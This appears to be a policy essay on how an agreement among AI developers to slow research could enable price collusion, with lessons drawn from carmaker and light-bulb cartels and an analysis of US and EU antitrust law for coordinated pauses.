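| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for its technical controls |
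| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is complying |

The last item is worded more weakly than the rest. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by then.

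These dates make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, which no one could do in September. But Stan points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Without a reporting date, an auditor who found a serious problem in January might not report it until the company had trained and released its next model.

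## Checking whether research cooperation spreads to prices

Monthly reports on each developer's computing power would help rivals detect a breach of a research limit, but they could also help them fix prices. A developer that knows its rivals have no spare chips can charge more without losing many customers to them. Other kinds of research cooperation can also make price collusion easier, and there is some evidence that firms have used research ventures for this.

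### How joint research can support price collusion

Research cooperation can spread to prices most simply through conversation, because executives who meet every month to discuss research can also discuss prices. A company that keeps its promises about research also gives its rivals a reason to trust it on prices.

Sharing research also makes firms' costs more alike, so they find it easier to agree on a price. When both bakeries could bake a crate for $10, the owners' best joint price was $55. An owner who spent $30 to bake a crate would want to charge $65. If a shared baking method cut that cost to $10, both owners would want to charge $55.

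Cabral (2000), in *R&D cooperation and product market competition*, summarises the economist Stephen Martin's argument that firms can sustain more price collusion if a price cut would also end their research agreement, because each firm then has more to lose. In the bakery cartel, cheating paid only for an owner who valued a dollar tomorrow at less than 53 cents today. If the owners also shared a research notebook worth $50 a day to each of them, and a price cut would end the sharing, an owner who cheated would lose $162.50 a day after the first day instead of $112.50. The threshold would fall to 44 cents. Sharing the notebook could therefore sustain a price cartel among some owners who would otherwise be too impatient to maintain one.

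Cabral's own model has less predictable results, because partners can't see how hard the others are working. In some cases, the partners do best by keeping prices low until they make a discovery. A firm that earns little from the old product has more to gain from replacing it, so it has a stronger reason to do its share of the research.

In other cases, partners delay research to protect a price cartel. Cabral gives an example in which an improved product triples demand and both firms sell everything they can make. Neither firm then has spare output to take the other's customers, so neither can threaten a price war. If the firms need that threat to keep prices high today, they may prefer to delay the discovery. A much better AI model could have the same effect if demand for it used up every developer's chips. Developers that were already fixing prices might therefore welcome a slowdown for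 reasons unrelated to safety.

### Evidence from American research ventures

Sovinsky (2021), in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, used a change in antitrust policy to look for hidden collusion. In 1993, the US Department of Justice made it much easier for a company to escape prosecution by being the first member of a cartel to confess. From late 1994, individual employees could also confess on their own. Applications for amnesty rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The change made price collusion riskier but did not affect the benefits of joint research, so firms that wanted only the research had no obvious reason to stop joining ventures.

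Sovinsky combined company accounts with records of ventures that firms registered with the government between 1986 and 2001. Sovinsky then estimated each firm's chance of joining each venture open to it, adjusting for the firm's size and cash, the venture's membership and the likely effect on research spending.

| Industry | Average fall in the chance of joining a venture | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
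| Computers and semiconductors | 41% | 21–90% |
| Telecommunications | 34% | 20–94% |
| Petroleum refining | 33% | 24–54% |

These percentage changes are large, but they start from a low base. On the broadest definition of the computer industry, a firm had only about a 1% chance of joining a given venture in a given year, and the policy cut that chance by 28%. The effect was generally stronger for ventures whose members had more of the market. It was strongest among makers of memory chips and microprocessors, which is consistent with a known price-fixing case. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty to fixing memory-chip prices and paid more than $732 million in fines, while Micron avoided a criminal fine by confessing. The companies had taken part in various research ventures, and Micron had been a member of Sematech.

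The policy changed for every company at once, so Sovinsky had no unaffected group to compare them with. Sovinsky accepts that the dot-com boom and upheavals in telecommunications could explain some of the fall. The effect mostly disappeared when the policy change was assigned to a different year, which is reassuring. But Sovinsky chose these three industries partly because of their history of antitrust suits, and in a sample from all industries, the chance of joining fell by only 1.5–4%. The estimates also show which firms joined ventures, not what they charged, and some honest firms may have stayed out because they became more nervous about meeting rivals.

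In *Collusion through Joint R&D*, Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010) looked at how firms' market shares changed after they joined a research joint venture. Members should take customers from outsiders if the venture lowers their costs, but lose customers if they collude to raise prices. A fall in members' market share is therefore a sign that collusion outweighs any savings.

The study began with 785 ventures registered between 1985 and 1999 and matched 1,013 member firms to company accounts. Members of ventures without direct competitors gained about 3.4 percentage points of market share over three years. Members of ventures that included competitors lost 0.2 points on average, too little to distinguish from zero.

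The losses were larger for firms that cooperated with many of their competitors, often through several ventures. In 1999, the oil company Chevron cooperated with nine of its 31 competitors, but with no more than five in any one venture. Firms in the largest quarter of these networks lost 2.8 points. Duso and colleagues estimate that collusion starts to outweigh the savings when a firm cooperates with more than about 18% of its competitors. In a market with six AI developers, a developer that cooperated with one of its five rivals would exceed that threshold, at 20%.

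The test misses collusion when the savings are large enough to hide it, and it can't work if every firm in the industry joins. It can also wrongly indicate collusion, since members that free-ride on one another's research may lose customers to outsiders without fixing any prices. Duso and colleagues checked whether large ventures were simply inefficient, and found that members of large ventures between non-competitors gained market share. But direct competitors have more reason to free-ride, so this check doesn't rule out free-riding among them. A restraint agreement would probably fail the test even if nobody discussed prices, because it would deliberately slow its members while outsiders carried on.

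Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides who cooperates. *Does R&D cooperation facilitate price collusion?* (Suetens, 2008) found that members of a research venture were more likely to collude on price.

### When fixing prices speeds up research

Firms semi-collude when they collude on one decision and compete on another. *Semicollusion* (Steen and Sørgard, 2009) gives the example of firms that fix prices but compete on advertising. AI developers could fix prices and compete on capability.

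Suppose two developers share a market in which customers pay $20 billion a year more than it costs to serve them. Doing x units of research costs a developer $x² billion, and each unit by which it leads its rival moves 20% of the market to it. Each developer adds research until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

2x = 0.2 × 20

x = 2

Each spends $4 billion on research and keeps $6 billion of its $10 billion margin. If they fix prices and double the total margin to $40 billion, x rises to 4. Each now spends $16 billion and keeps only $4 billion.

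| Billions of dollars a year | Competitive prices | Fixed prices |
|---|---|---|
| Research by each developer without a limit | 4 | 16 |
| Profit of each developer without a limit | 6 | 4 |
| Profit of each if both keep to a research limit of 1 | 9 | 19 |
| Gain from breaking the limit while the rival keeps to it | 1 | 8.75 |

*Disadvantageous semicollusion* (Fershtman and Gandal, 1994) makes the same argument, that firms can lose by colluding on price because they then compete harder in other ways. AI developers, for example, might compete harder on computing capacity. *Capital investments and price agreements in semicollusive markets* (Fershtman and Muller, 1986) studies firms that fix prices while competing in long-term investment. *Advantageous Semi-Collusion* (Brod and Shivakumar, 1999), however, shows that when research leaks between firms, a price cartel can leave firms and customers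 both better off or both worse off.

The table shows two reasons for anyone running a research limit to watch prices. First, the limit gives developers a reason to fix them. Without a limit, fixing prices lowers each developer's profit from $6 billion to $4 billion. With a limit, it raises profit from $9 billion to $19 billion, because developers can no longer spend the extra money on competing with each other. Second, high prices make the temptation to break the limit nearly nine times as large.

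Members of real price cartels also tend to do more research. Kang (2025), in *Price-Fixing Cartels and Firm Innovation*, collected 461 US cartel cases from 1975 to 2016, involving 1,818 firms, and compared the firms with others in neighbouring industries. After a cartel formed, its members filed 28% more patents and spent 16% more on research, about $76 million a year for each firm. They also patented in a wider range of technologies. The increase came from cartels with a large share of their market, whose members filed 34% more patents, while members of weaker cartels showed no clear change.

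Kang attributes at least a quarter of the increase in research to the extra money and as much as three-quarters to managers' expectations of higher future profits. However, firms choose when to form a cartel, and those that foresee a promising technology may be keener on both collusion and research. If collusion caused the increase, research should fall when a cartel breaks up. Patent filings gradually returned to their old level over several years, but the average fall of 7% in the first four years was too imprecisely estimated to distinguish from no change.

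The effect was largest in fast-growing industries that patent heavily, which makes a similar effect in AI more plausible. Developers that raise most of their money from investors may have less use for the extra cash, but higher expected profits would still make being ahead more valuable. AI developers that stopped competing on price could therefore race harder on capability, unless an effective limit prevented it.

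### What an AI agreement should keep apart

Sovinsky suggests that antitrust authorities look more closely at ventures whose members have a large joint share of a concentrated market. An agreement among the leading AI developers would fit that description from the start and would also exceed Duso and colleagues' 18% threshold. Those measures are a reason to monitor the agreement, but they don't indicate whether its members are behaving badly.

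The first safeguard is to limit what members learn about each other. The division below is a judgment about what a restraint agreement needs.

| Information | Who should receive it |
|---|---|
| Safety findings, incident reports and failed safeguards | All members |
| Computing power used for research, and the capabilities of unreleased models | An independent evaluator, who tells members only whether each company is within the limit |
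| Planned release dates and spare capacity for customers | The evaluator, only where needed to check the limit |
| Prices, discounts, costs and sales | A separate price monitor, who receives each company's figures directly and doesn't pass them on |

Publishing only industry totals wouldn't solve the problem, because in an agreement between two developers, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. With three, each learns the other two's combined figure. Members need to hear about a breach quickly, but they can learn that a rival has exceeded its limit without learning how many chips it has.

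Penalties need the same separation. Temporary loss of access to shared safety findings is a believable punishment for breaking a research limit, but by Martin's argument it could also punish a developer for cutting its prices. Only an independent body should be able to suspend access, and only for breaches of the research or safety terms. The agreement should also let members and their employees report price-fixing to the authorities without losing access. (These safeguards would supplement whatever competition law requires.)

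The price monitor can't treat every price rise as suspicious, because a limit on research can raise prices by itself. The earlier example of two firms doing research to lower their costs shows this at a spillover rate of 0.1. The last row adds an agreement on price.

| | Unit cost | Price | Margin on each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm sets its own research budget | 69.8 | 113.2 | 43.4 |
| The firms limit research together | 84.5 | 123.0 | 38.5 |
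| They limit research and fix prices | 84.5 | 142.2 | 57.8 |

The price rises in both of the last two rows, but the margin falls when the firms limit only research. The monitor should therefore compare what customers pay for a fixed set of tasks, done to the same standard, with the cost of the computing power those tasks use. A price per word of output could mislead, since one model may need far more words than another to finish the same task.

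A shortage of chips can also raise margins, but developers would then be serving as many customers as they could. If they were fixing prices, they would serve fewer and might move the spare chips to research, which the evaluator's register of chip use would show. Comparing their prices with outsiders' prices helps less, because competitors outside a cartel also benefit from the higher prices, as Kang notes, and would probably raise their own.

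Any of these changes would be a good reason to open an inquiry:

- Members' margins on comparable tasks rise by more than 10% and stay up for two quarters, although they have chips to spare. No study supports that exact figure, but price-fixing raised margins by half in the illustration.
- Several members raise prices, end discounts or tighten usage limits within days of a joint meeting, without a common change in costs.
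- Members stop bidding for one another's large customers, and their shares of the market stop moving while margins rise.
- Members lose customers to outsiders whose models are no better, while charging more than those outsiders for the same work.

The last test accounts for the customers that members would lose simply because the agreement had slowed their research. None of these signs proves collusion, since companies can raise prices together by watching each other's websites. Investigators would have to examine messages and meeting records and ask whether each company could explain its decision without referring to what it expected its rivals to do.

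## Lessons from industries that agreed to hold technology back

Meeting records and internal messages have exposed agreements between rivals to hold back technology, as well as agreements to fix prices. The US government accused American carmakers of delaying pollution controls, German carmakers admitted limiting the equipment that cleaned their diesel exhaust, and the world's main light-bulb makers shortened the life of their bulbs. These cases are useful precedents for a restraint agreement because the companies limited what they would develop or sell.

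### The American carmakers and smog

In the early 1950s, it became clear that cars were a major source of smog. The carmakers responded in July 1955 by agreeing to license their pollution-control patents to one another and exchange all the technical data. According to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Real, 1973), a federal judge's ruling on later claims against them, they also agreed that no company would publish its development data or offer a finished device to the public unless all the others consented. The judge saw nothing illegal in the cross-licensing itself. The veto, however, could allow the companies to use their joint research to delay the technology together.

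The companies could watch one another by comparing plans through a subcommittee of their trade association. An appendix to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) lists hundreds of reports from these exchanges. On 17 December 1968, for example, American Motors, Chrysler, Ford and General Motors each presented their emission controls for the 1970 models. A company that planned to do better than its rivals would have had to tell them or hide its plans.

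Sharing patents can also weaken the reason to invent this kind of device. Suppose four carmakers each sell two million cars a year, and a state will require a $10 device on every new car once somebody proves it works. Buyers won't pay extra for it. A carmaker that invents the device and charges its three rivals a royalty of $5 a car collects $30 million a year and spends $20 million fitting its own cars, so it gains $10 million a year. If the four have promised to license their inventions to one another for free, the inventor and each of its rivals lose $20 million a year, so all four are better off if nobody proves the device works.

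An inventor outside the agreement still has a reason to prove that the withheld technology works. Time's *Autos*, a report on the government's lawsuit, says the government accused the carmakers of acting only because outside companies had developed similar devices, and of using their agreement to hold down what they would pay for outsiders' patents. Two outside firms, W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry, had developed exhaust controls, but the carmakers rejected both and adopted two systems of their own.

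The government sued in January 1969, alleging a conspiracy that had begun in 1953, as The Pop History Dig recounts. A grand jury had already spent 18 months on the evidence without indicting anyone. After eight months of negotiation, the companies accepted a consent decree, a court order that settles a case without a trial. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), from the same court, notes that they would not have settled if they had been required to admit liability.

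Because there was no trial, nobody established how much the agreement had slowed the technology. The states and cities that sued afterwards claimed that the carmakers could have fitted one device, which feeds crankcase fumes back into the engine, to their 1960 models. It reached California a year later and the rest of the country in the 1963 models. The plaintiffs also claimed that an improved version could have come with the 1961 models but didn't become standard nationwide until 1968. But they conceded that they weren't asking the court to rule on any specific delay. Real described the results of the joint program as "less than spectacular", and reported the plaintiffs' remark that the companies were "now competing like crazy". The later competition is weak evidence that the agreement had mattered, since new emission standards would also have made the companies work harder.

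The plaintiffs wanted the carmakers to fit emission controls to cars already on the road. The judge refused because antitrust law allowed courts to restore competition but not to order a cleanup of the air. A court that ends a harmful agreement may therefore be unable to repair the damage the agreement caused.

The original decree banned the companies from sharing confidential emissions technology and from presenting a united front to regulators. In 1981, the government and the companies tried to let it lapse. Curtis (1982), in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*, set that attempt aside because the government hadn't explained the change or asked for public comments. The 1982 version, which expired after five years, allowed joint research but still banned any agreement to delay a device. It also required the companies to send the government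 a copy of any agreement with another manufacturer to restrict publicity about their research.

### The German carmakers and diesel exhaust

Large diesel cars can clean their exhaust by spraying it with a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, which turns poisonous nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. A car that uses more of the fluid pollutes less, but needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, coordinated their tank sizes and how far a car could travel between refills. They also told one another how much fluid they expected their cars to use.

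Their reasons were commercial. *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that managers wanted light, cheap tanks that left room in the trunk for golf bags, and that none of the companies wanted customers to refill more than once a year. Transport & Environment's *Cartel scandals reveal auto industry its own worst enemy* relays *Der Spiegel*'s claim that the companies agreed on eight-litre tanks to avoid "an arms race of tank sizes". The tanks they sold varied much more in size, so that figure can't have applied to every model.

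Engineers kept track of the arrangement through meetings and emails, and wrote much of it down. The members had worked together on research for years, so they could have punished a defector by leaving it out of future projects. Alé-Chilet and colleagues had no data on whether they did.

Members had an unusual reason to keep to this agreement, because polluting together made each of them less likely to be punished. Suppose a carmaker could earn an extra €100 million by fitting small tanks while its two rivals fitted large ones, but would face a 30% chance of a €400 million penalty for polluting. The expected penalty of €120 million exceeds the gain, so it complies with the law. If all three fit small tanks, each earns only €60 million extra, because none takes customers from the others. But a regulator comparing them sees nothing odd, no honest rival complains, and the government may hesitate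 to punish a whole industry. If the chance of a penalty falls to 10%, the expected penalty is €40 million, and each carmaker gains €20 million by polluting. Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that the real agreement cut the members' expected penalties by at least €69–345 million. In the example above, an expected antitrust fine of more than €20 million per company would restore the incentive to comply.

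The European Commission, the EU's competition authority, punished coordination that ran from June 2009 to October 2014. Inspectors arrived at the companies in October 2017, after an American investigation into Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests made exposure likely. Daimler then confessed, and Volkswagen followed. In July 2021, the Commission imposed fines of €875,189,000, according to IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021). Volkswagen's share was about €502 million and BMW's €373 million. Daimler avoided a €727 million fine by confessing first.

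The Commission argued that the companies could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required but agreed not to compete on doing so. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) quotes the Commission's competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, as saying that they "possessed the technology" to clean it better. A company that chooses on its own to meet only the legal minimum breaks no competition rule, but these companies assured one another that none would exceed it.

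Alé-Chilet and colleagues dispute that the cars met even the minimum. On the road, diesel cars with this technology emitted about three times the legal limit on average, and nearly three-quarters of the models tested exceeded it. The average tank held 16 litres, and the cars would have needed about 13 more to comply. At their estimate of €42 a litre, the extra capacity would have cost the manufacturer about €550 a car. They estimate the harm from the agreement, after subtracting the benefits of cheaper cars and bigger trunks, at between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion.

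The range is wide partly because nobody knows what the companies would have done separately. The study's scenarios include one in which the whole industry would have complied and another in which it would have polluted too much even without the agreement, though less than it did. Carmakers outside the group also fitted tanks that were too small, and the group's cars carried only about 8% less fluid than theirs, relative to the diesel burned. The outsiders may have been following the group's lead or exploiting the same weak tests. After the EU introduced tougher tests, the group's cars carried more fluid and their emissions fell from 2.8 times the limit to about 1.5 times, so the technology was evidently capable of more than the companies had used it for.

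The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from the head of its competition department, lists eight kinds of cooperation among the engineers that officials saw no reason to take action against. The table's last column suggests rough equivalents for AI developers.

| What the carmakers did together | Why officials accepted it | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for dosing the fluid | Each company adapted it to its own cars, and it didn't seem to make cleaning less effective | Monitoring software that each developer configures |
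| Focused joint work on liquid systems | Each could still develop and sell other systems | A joint project on one safety method |
| Standardised the filler neck | Any bottle or pump would fit | A common format for incident reports |
| Wrote minimum quality requirements for parts | Each could demand more | Minimum qualifications for auditors |
| Discussed quality standards for the fluid | Producers could make one fluid for every car | Common specifications for safety test data |
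| Discussed warnings to refill | Customers were unlikely to choose a car for its warnings | Common warnings to users |
| Discussed a refill network | The companies shared only anonymous, combined data on demand | Planning a shared testing center |
| Prepared a common position on future laws | It aimed only to influence legislation | Joint comments on a bill |

Unlike an agreed tank size, most of these arrangements left each company free to do better than the others. The letter gives the officials' view, not a formal decision, and the law that would apply to AI developers may differ. The letter is also more lenient on joint lobbying than the original American decree was.

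### The light-bulb makers

Conversable Economist's *The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence* (2014) records that light bulb makers formed what became known as the Phoebus cartel in 1924, when they signed the "Convention for the Development and Progress of the International Incandescent Electric Lamp". Members included Osram of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands, and General Electric took part through its overseas companies. They limited the life of household bulbs to 1,000 hours, when 1,500 to 2,000 had been common, according to EC&M's *Lightbulb Cartel a Dark Spot in Lighting History*. They also fixed prices and set production quotas.

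Members had to send their bulbs to a central laboratory in Switzerland, and paid a fine if the bulbs lasted too long. By 1929, the cartel had a table that set the fine by the number of extra hours. Today I Found Out's *The Great Light Bulb Conspiracy* reports that the average life fell from 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,200 in 1933. Even with testing and fines, the cartel took years to approach its own limit. One difficulty was that a bulb built for a slightly higher voltage than the customer's supply lasts longer, so Anton Philips, the head of Philips, warned another executive against "paying no attention to voltages".

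The agreement was supposed to run until 1955, but the Second World War ended it in 1939.

People still argue about whether the limit had a sound technical reason. A hotter filament gives more light for the same electricity but burns out sooner. By a common engineering rule of thumb, a bulb designed for 1,000 hours gives about 13% more light per watt than one designed for 2,500. To match a short-lived 60-watt bulb, the long-lived one would need about 68 watts, which adds 8 kilowatt-hours over 1,000 hours. In that time, the customer uses up one short-lived bulb or 40% of a long-lived one. The short-lived bulb therefore saves money only if a bulb costs less than about 13 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

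*Incandescent Light Bulb Lifetime*, a post that sets out the engineering case, notes that mass-market bulbs sold after the cartel ended still lasted about 1,000 hours, which suggests that the figure wasn't absurd. A British government commission reached a similar view in 1951, dismissing the charge of planned obsolescence and finding that no single life was right for every customer. An American court accepted in 1949 that a bulb's life and brightness were linked, but found that General Electric chose the life mainly for profit.

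Both could be right. A 1,000-hour life may have suited customers who could buy cheap bulbs, but the cartel kept bulbs expensive, which made longer-lasting ones more valuable to customers. If the members had cared only about efficiency, they could have printed each bulb's life and brightness on the box and let customers choose.

### How far the lessons apply to AI

Cleaner exhaust would have reduced harm to people who had no say in the German carmakers' agreements. Longer-lived bulbs would mostly have saved customers money. An AI restraint agreement is meant to slow a technology that may itself cause harm, so delay could help the public. But the same AI technology can sometimes both cause harm and reduce it. A model that finds flaws in software can help people defend a network or attack it, and an agreement that delays the model delays both uses. Developers that agreed to cap safety testing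 would be repeating the carmakers' offence almost exactly.

Profit doesn't indicate which kind of agreement the members have made. The carmakers saved money by holding back, and so did the research cartel in the earlier patent race. An AI agreement with a genuine safety purpose could look as profitable as the smog agreement.

Nor does the stated purpose settle it. Chrysler replied to the smog lawsuit that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution, according to Time. That may have been sincere, since the companies really did exchange a great deal of research. A designer can make it harder to hide delay behind safety by writing a few terms into the agreement:

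- It names the capability research that it limits, and everything else stays open to competition.
- No developer needs a rival's consent to publish a safety finding or adopt a safeguard.
- Every common safety standard is a minimum.
- An independent evaluator tests safety tools from outside companies and publishes the results, so that members can't quietly reject them together.
- The limit expires on a fixed date unless the members publish new evidence that it's still needed.

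The Phoebus laboratory shows that a shared testing body can make a limit workable among companies that would each like to exceed it. The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI could play a similar role. The cartel's table of fines is also an example of how to penalize violations without ending the agreement. But a laboratory can enforce a bad limit just as effectively as a good one, which is another reason not to let the companies choose the limit alone. Testing AI models is also harder than testing bulbs. Phoebus's testers could leave a bulb burning and find out within six weeks whether it passed 1,000 hours, whereas an AI evaluator needs access to models that the public can't buy.

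As far as the records show, none of the three agreements collapsed because a member broke away. The light-bulb limit and the American carmakers' agreement each lasted about 14 years. That is encouraging for AI restraint, but agreements that fell apart within weeks would have left little evidence for historians or prosecutors to find. The carmakers also had little to gain by defecting, because customers wouldn't pay much for cleaner exhaust. A bulb maker could win customers with a longer-lasting bulb, and an AI developer could win far more with a stronger model. The bulb makers' testing and fines are therefore a better guide to what an AI limit would need than the carmakers' committee meetings.

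## Testing a restraint agreement against competition law

The light-bulb makers' laboratory and table of fines helped enforce their limit, but also left clear evidence of an agreement between competitors. An AI restraint agreement with the same features would leave the same kind of evidence, so its members need to know in advance whether it is legal.

The main US rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits any "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and customers can all sue. Customers who win collect treble damages (three times what they lost). Suppose ten million subscribers each pay $240 a year for an AI model, and an agreement to slow down reduces the value of each subscription by $12 a year. The subscribers would lose $120 million a year, and if they won, the companies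 would owe them $360 million for each year the agreement lasted.

A court would ask whether the companies made an agreement at all, whether the limit they agreed on stands alone or is needed for a wider joint project, and whether safety can count as a benefit.

### Is there an agreement?

A developer that decides alone to pause doesn't break Section 1, even if it hopes its rivals will follow. Companies can also watch one another and separately reach the same decision. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can't rely on parallel conduct alone and must allege facts that suggest an agreement.

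But the agreement doesn't have to be written or enforceable. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a Justice Department manual on criminal cases that treats the understanding between competitors as the offence, whether or not they act on it.

OpenAI's charter shows how easily a promise can become an agreement. OpenAI could act alone to keep its promise to stop competing with a rival project, but it would need the other developer's consent to keep its promise to assist that project. Felstead argues that carrying out both promises could therefore amount to an illegal agreement to limit output.

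### A bare limit or part of a joint project?

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the association that runs American college sports had limited how many football games each college could show on television. The Supreme Court said agreements to limit output are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because colleges can't offer football unless they agree on such things as the size of the field and the number of players. The association still lost because its limits had raised prices and kept games off the air.

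That exception fits an AI pause poorly, because a developer can build and sell a model without help from its rivals. A pause has a better chance if a joint project can't work without it. In their 2000 guidelines, the Justice Department and the FTC said they would apply the rule of reason to a restriction that was "reasonably related" to a productive joint activity and "reasonably necessary" to achieve its benefits.

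Suppose three developers build a shared center that tests models for dangerous skills. A rule against training models on the test questions restricts each member, but the tests would be worthless without it. A rule that members delay releasing a new model for the two weeks the tests take is also fairly easy to defend. But the center doesn't need a rule against training models above a certain size, so a court could treat that rule as a bare limit on output, even if it appeared in the same contract.

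Courts also hesitate to apply the per se rule to kinds of agreement they have little experience with, which may help the developers. However, the Court said in *NCAA* that lack of experience wasn't its reason for using the rule of reason.

### Can safety count as a benefit?

Under the rule of reason, a court must still decide which benefits to weigh. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers couldn't defend their ban by arguing that competition was harmful.

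The usual argument for an AI pause, that competition leads companies to cut corners on safety, is uncomfortably close to the engineers' argument. Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had bought nothing from them. But a badly designed bridge can also kill people who had no say in hiring the engineer. The difference is mainly scale, and a court might not think that changes the rule.

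Safety can count in an agreement's favor when it makes a product more attractive to buyers. Developers could argue that shared tests help customers choose a model, or that one company's accident would scare customers away from all of them. Benefits to people other than customers are harder to count. Suppose a pause costs customers $2 billion in delayed improvements but lowers the expected harm to other people by $50 billion. An economist would favor the pause, but a court that strictly followed the engineers' case would count only the $2 billion loss to customers.

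### Four ways to pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most detailed scheme for a pause in their 2023 paper *Coordinated pausing*. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, and publishes no related research. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models. The developers resume only after someone has investigated the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

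Felstead goes through the four versions of the scheme, and the legal risk depends on who commits to what.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Legal risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure; each developer decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when any model fails | Uncertain, with some chance of the rule of reason |
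| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | High, because a court may apply the per se rule |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None for doing what the law requires |

Developers who each contract with a mutual auditor are trying to get the effect of a pact without signing one. The separate contracts may not help much, since courts can find an agreement among competitors who each sign with a common partner expecting the others to do the same. The developers' better argument is that the auditor applies objective tests and has no discretion, so nobody can use a pause to protect a favored company. But one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

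### *Buist v. Anthropic*

An executive's public promise to slow down if others do falls somewhere between a voluntary pause and a pact. On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had made an illegal agreement through such promises. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

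The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) quotes their claim that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They allege harm because a subscription is worth less if the product improves more slowly than it would have under competition. They want treble damages and a court order to stop the coordination. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to under the engineers' case.

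They also present Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent.

The case has several weak points:

- The executives agreed on a direction but not on a speed, a date or a penalty. The clearest promise in their replies was to admit outside evaluators, which doesn't slow anyone's research.
- The complaint contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. Its best evidence of private contact is OpenAI's work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which concerned safety and didn't include SpaceXAI.
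- Much of what the executives said was a request for government action. US law lets companies lobby together, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to that.
- To collect damages, the plaintiffs must show that the products actually improved more slowly. Google took the lead in the rankings with a new model in early November, which won't help them.

The last weakness matters less for the court order, because plaintiffs can get one by showing a threatened loss. As of 20 September, the case had gone no further than the complaint, so no judge had ruled on any of these points. If the case survives the companies' first attempt to have it dismissed, the plaintiffs can demand their internal emails and messages. Even a weak complaint can therefore be a serious problem for companies that have been talking to one another.

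### The National Cooperative Research Act

Congress gave joint research some protection in 1984 by passing the National Cooperative Research Act, after supporters argued that the threat of lawsuits and the per se rule was holding back American technology. In 1993 it extended the law to joint production, and in 2004 to organisations that set technical standards. The American research ventures in Sovinsky's study of collusion had registered under the act.

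Felstead describes three benefits. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. A venture that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC owes only actual damages if it loses, so the $360 million in the earlier example would fall to $120 million. If the venture wins, it may recover its legal fees.

The law covers joint experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so it could protect developers who design safety tests together or compare ways of measuring how reliable a model is. But it protects people who are "making or performing a contract", so it may not cover a researcher who phones a rival about a newly discovered flaw. Just Security similarly argues that notification suits formal ventures better than researchers who need to warn each other quickly.

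A pause probably falls outside the protections of the law, which Congress wrote to encourage firms to do more research together. The law's definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict the "marketing, distribution, or provision" of a member's products, such as an agreement to delay releases. It also excludes most agreements that restrict members' other research, such as a limit on training in their separate laboratories. Neither exclusion makes a pause illegal, but the members would face the ordinary antitrust tests and could owe treble damages if they lost.

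The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI might qualify as a standards organisation if it follows open and balanced procedures. Even then, the 2004 extension would protect the organisation but not the companies that take part in it.

### The European exemption for joint research

An agreement that takes effect in Europe also has to comply with EU law, whoever signs it. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", and a pause is designed to limit technical development.

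The EU exempts many joint research agreements through Regulation 2023/1066, which works quite differently from the American law. As Felstead notes, the regulation's preamble says that joint research is most likely to produce progress when the partners bring complementary skills or assets.

| | US law of 1984, as extended | EU Regulation 2023/1066 |
|---|---|---|
| What a venture gets | The rule of reason, and lower damages if it notifies the authorities | Automatic exemption from the prohibition |
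| Size limit for competitors | None | A combined market share of 25% |
| Access to results | The members decide | Every member must have access to the final results |
| Effect of an agreed limit on output | The law doesn't protect the limit | The whole agreement generally loses its exemption |

The leading AI developers' combined share would probably exceed 25% of any market a regulator was likely to define. The last row matters even to smaller groups, because if developers put a pause and a joint safety project in the same contract, the safety project could lose its protection because of the pause. They should at least write separate contracts and make sure the safety project would still make sense without the pause.

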